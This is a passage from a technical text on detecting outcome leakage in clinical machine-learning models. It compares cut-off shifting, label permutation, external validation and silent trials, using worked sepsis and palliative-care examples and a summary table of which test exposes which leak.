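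For the steam traps, the most useful evidence would be an independent label. Malet and colleagues propose inspections by qualified staff who do not see the model's output, supported by controlled faults or by taking traps apart. They also recommend comparing the model with the original rules on those new labels. This comparison is necessary because a model that copied the rules perfectly would agree with the inspectors whenever the rules were right. If the 108-feature model agrees with the inspectors no better than the rules do, there is no evidence that it has learned more than the rules. If it does better, particularly on traps that the rules misclassified, it has learned something about faults.

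Two other checks would help detect leakage but would not settle the question. Removing temperature differences, cycling measures and ratios one group at a time would show which group the model depends on. Checking which features the labeling rules use would show which groups could reveal the label, but the team could not recover the rules' numerical thresholds. A feature that matters to the model but does not enter any rule, directly or through a related measurement, is probably a real signal.

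Late columns, whose values were recorded after prediction time, are easier to test because the analyst can replace the suspect value instead of deleting it. In a study of cancer trials, Fezzi replaced the number of patients recruited with the number planned. The model then loses only information that nobody had at prediction time and keeps the legitimate part of the column. Substitution does not help with an antibiotic order that was already in the record.

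### Moving the data cut-off earlier

Analysts can also look for leaks without suspecting a particular column by making the model work with older data. Let g be the gap between the last permitted record and the prediction time t. In the earlier notation, the features become:

x_g(t) = φ({r ∈ R : τ(r) ≤ t − g})

The analyst retrains the model for several values of the gap g and plots the AUROC against g. The patients, labels and prediction time must stay the same, or the curve will reflect a change of task as well as the effect of older data. This table shows invented results for three models that predict at hour 48 which patients will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

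| Gap g (hours) | Measurements only | Measurements and antibiotic orders | Measurements and discharge codes dated to admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

With measurements only, the AUROC declines gradually because older readings are less informative about the next 12 hours. With antibiotic orders, it drops sharply over the first two hours because doctors often place the orders shortly before the patient meets the criteria. With the codes, it barely changes because their false date puts them before every cut-off. A curve that stays high and flat is therefore as suspicious as one that drops sharply.

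Both patterns can occur without leakage. Some illnesses develop within an hour, and age predicts death equally well however far ahead the prediction is made, though seldom with an AUROC of 0.97. If performance drops sharply between two cut-offs, the analyst should list the records that fall between them and check which of them the model uses. The test is of little use for a questionnaire that parents answer once, because all the inputs are recorded at the same time.

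### Shuffling the labels

In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles the labels among patients, which destroys any real relationship between the labels and the features, and then retrains the model. The AUROC should then be about 0.5. A much higher value means that information about the shuffled labels still reaches the model. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who want to reuse published models, recommends this test when performance is higher than expected.

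The result depends on which steps the analyst repeats after shuffling the outcomes. In the 10,000 admissions, 316 patients have the palliative care code, including 120 of the 200 who died. If the analyst reassigns the 200 deaths at random, about 6 fall among the 316 patients, the same 2% as in the whole table. The code then predicts nothing and the AUROC falls to about 0.5, although the leak in the real data is unchanged. Coders assigned the code knowing which patients had really died, and the analyst cannot have the records recoded to match the shuffled outcomes. The test misses leaks from antibiotic orders and other staff responses for the same reason.

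A column that a program computes from the label behaves differently. Suppose each of the 10,000 patients comes from a different clinic, and the program replaces each clinic with its average outcome before splitting the table. With the encoder from the earlier section, an overall death rate of 0.02 and a weight of 1, the values are:

patient labelled as dead: (1 + 0.02) / (1 + 1) = 0.51

patient labelled as a survivor: (0 + 0.02) / (1 + 1) = 0.01

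If the analyst shuffles the labels before the encoding and reruns the program, the new column matches the shuffled labels, and the AUROC on the test rows is 1.0 although there is nothing to learn. If the analyst shuffles the labels after the encoding, the column still contains averages of the real labels, and the AUROC is 0.5. Shuffling just before training, the usual shortcut, therefore misses the leak. The analyst has to start from the raw table and repeat every step that uses the label, including selecting features, filling in missing values and cutting records at the event. To expose the leak at Duke, for example, the team would have had to give each randomly labelled child an onset time and cut the records again.

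When a scoring rule computes the label from questionnaire answers, the analyst shuffles each question's answers among the children and recomputes the label. If the model still predicts the recomputed label almost perfectly, it has learned the scoring rule, because the shuffled answers no longer describe any real child.

Shuffling can also test whether correcting features for a confounder such as age causes leakage. *Confound-leakage* recommends shuffling the features while leaving the confounder and the label in place, then applying the correction. Any performance above chance must come from the correction. Even a tiny correction can cause this. If a program subtracts 0.001 × age from a score of 3, the result is 2.94 for a 60-year-old and 2.97 for a 30-year-old. A decision tree can split between these values and recover the age, which may predict the disease.

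### What a small p-value means

A single run with shuffled labels is not enough to test for leakage on a small test set. Kolev and colleagues repeated their entire selection and fitting procedure 1,000 times with shuffled labels. The AUROC on the 53 people in the second group averaged 0.514, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, which is evidence that the procedure did not leak the labels. But the standard deviation was 0.248, so a single shuffled run could easily have reached 0.75.

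Kolev and colleagues also report that none of the 1,000 shuffled runs matched the real AUROC of 1.000, which gives p = 0.001. This comparison tests only whether the real labels are related to the features at all. A model built on the palliative care code would also have a very small p-value.

*bioLeak* measures how well this second comparison detects leaks. Its test keeps the model's predictions fixed and shuffles only the labels they are compared with. The simulations insert one leaking column at a time into datasets whose other features contain no signal. The table shows how often the test and a scan of single columns flagged a leak.

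| Column inserted | Permutation test, 100 rows | Permutation test, 250 rows | Scan of single columns, 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Average outcome of the same person's records | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Average outcome of the laboratory batch | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| The outcome with slight noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A later value of a biomarker | 9% | 9% | 0% |

The permutation test performed well here only because the clean data contained no signal. In simulations with a real signal, it flagged 84% of the clean datasets as leaky. Clinical models are normally built on data with some signal, so in practice an alarm from this test is almost no evidence of leakage. The later biomarker value went undetected because it carried no information about the outcome in these datasets.

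The software also has a scan that combines all the columns before testing them. When the data had no real signal, the scan flagged 74% of the leaking datasets and 6% of the clean ones. When the data had a real signal, it flagged every dataset, including the clean ones.

In an experiment on gene data from 2,015 ovarian tumours, the single-column scan missed a noisy leak. Adding three leaking columns, one of them a copy of the outcome with heavy noise, raised the AUROC for predicting three-year survival from 0.717 to 0.810. The noisy copy had an AUROC of 0.77, below the scan's threshold of 0.95 (0.54 against 0.9 on the scan's own scale). The combined scan separated the leaking data (p = 0.01) from a clean version (p = 0.27), but its behaviour in the simulations makes that result hard to rely on.

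### Later patients and other hospitals

Testing at another hospital exposes a leak only if the leak is weaker there. Suppose the AUROC without the leak is 0.70 everywhere and 2% of survivors have the palliative care code. A model developed at a hospital where coders assign the code to 60% of the patients who die has an AUROC of 0.87, according to the formula for a leaking binary column.

| Hospital where researchers test the model | Share of deaths with the code | AUROC |
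|---|---|---|
| Same coding habits | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Less frequent coding | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| More frequent coding | 0.90 | 0.96 |

At a hospital with the same coding habits, the model appears to transfer perfectly. Where coders use the code more often, it appears to improve. At all three hospitals, it would score 0.70 or less on the ward, because the code is blank at hour 24. Testing on patients from a later year at the original hospital gives a result like the one in the first row of the table, unless coding has changed. Such a test did not reveal the leak in the Duke sepsis model.

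The study by Kolev and colleagues shows the same weakness with a fault other than leakage. Their model reached a perfect AUROC on data from a different hospital and a different type of measuring device, but the external dataset had the same design flaw as the original, because both compared sepsis patients with healthy people. At its standard threshold, the model labelled 70 of 75 uninfected intensive-care patients as septic.

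Researchers can make a test at a second hospital more sensitive to leakage by requesting its records as they stood at prediction time instead of a finished extract. If that is impossible, they can find out when staff there fill in each column. A fall in AUROC at the second hospital may still have causes other than leakage, since the patients, equipment and treatment also differ.

### The silent trial

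In a silent trial, the developers freeze the model and its data preparation steps, connect them to the live record, and store every score with its time and inputs, without showing the scores to ward staff. They add the outcomes once these are known. Tang and colleagues sent a notification to the development team's private message channel whenever a child's score passed 0.85.

Some test results are available before any outcomes are known. If a model should average two alarms a day and the alarms are independent, it would produce ten or more in a day by chance about once in 20,000 days. The Duke model produced about 30 a day. Developers can also compare how often each column has a value in the live data and in the extract. The palliative care code appears in 3.2% of the 10,000 admissions in the extract but in none at hour 24 on the ward, so this check would find it on the first day.

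Estimating AUROC takes longer because it requires enough patients with the outcome. The Duke trial covered more than 1,475 hospital encounters in two months. At the earlier sepsis rate of 2.65%, about 39 of them would have involved sepsis, which is enough to detect a large drop in AUROC but not a small one.

A silent trial does not expose leaks from inputs that are available on the ward, such as questionnaire answers and antibiotic orders. For orders, developers also need to evaluate the model only on scores from before the first order, as Kamran and colleagues did for the Epic model.

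A drop in performance during a silent trial does not prove that there was a leak. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of immune-based treatment. In a three-month silent trial on 884 notes, the system performed worse than it had on older notes. The researchers attributed this to changes in how staff wrote notes and in which patients they saw.

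Scoring the same patients twice would help separate these explanations. After the patients go home, the developers extract the completed records of their stays and run the unchanged model on them. If the AUROC is high on the extract and low on the live data, the cause lies in the data, because the patients and the model are identical. The most likely causes are then columns filled in late and faults in the live connection. If the AUROC is low on both, the patients or their care has probably changed. Ötles and colleagues used this kind of comparison at the University of Michigan.

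### Which test exposes which leak

No test covers all four ways an outcome can get into the features. The table assumes that the analyst repeats every preparation step after shuffling the labels, and that the other hospital supplies a finished extract.

| Test | Features that define the label | Features recorded after the outcome | Clinicians' orders and treatments | Information added by data preparation |
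|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with baselines | Yes, against the rule itself | Only strong leaks | Yes, against a list of current orders | Only strong leaks |
| Each column alone | Finds a total score, misses single answers | Finds strong columns, misses a code on 60% of deaths | Seldom | Finds some encoded columns, misses clues such as record length |
| Importance ranking | Partly: the answers share the credit | Yes, if the reader knows when staff fill in the column | Yes, if the reader recognises the orders | Sometimes, as an implausible top column |
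| Removing groups and retraining | Measures reliance on the rule's inputs | Measures reliance, best by substituting earlier values | Measures reliance on orders, not whether they are legitimate | Only if the leak sits in removable columns |
| Earlier data cut-off | Only for repeated measurements such as creatinine | Cliff if the dates are right, flat curve if backdated | Cliff near the first order | Seldom |
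| Shuffling labels and rerunning everything | No, unless the analyst also recomputes the label from shuffled inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Later patients or another hospital | No, if the rule is the same | Only if recording habits differ | Only if ordering habits differ | No, if the preparation is the same |
| Silent trial | No | Yes | Only with scores from before the first order | Yes, if the step needs the outcome or the finished record |
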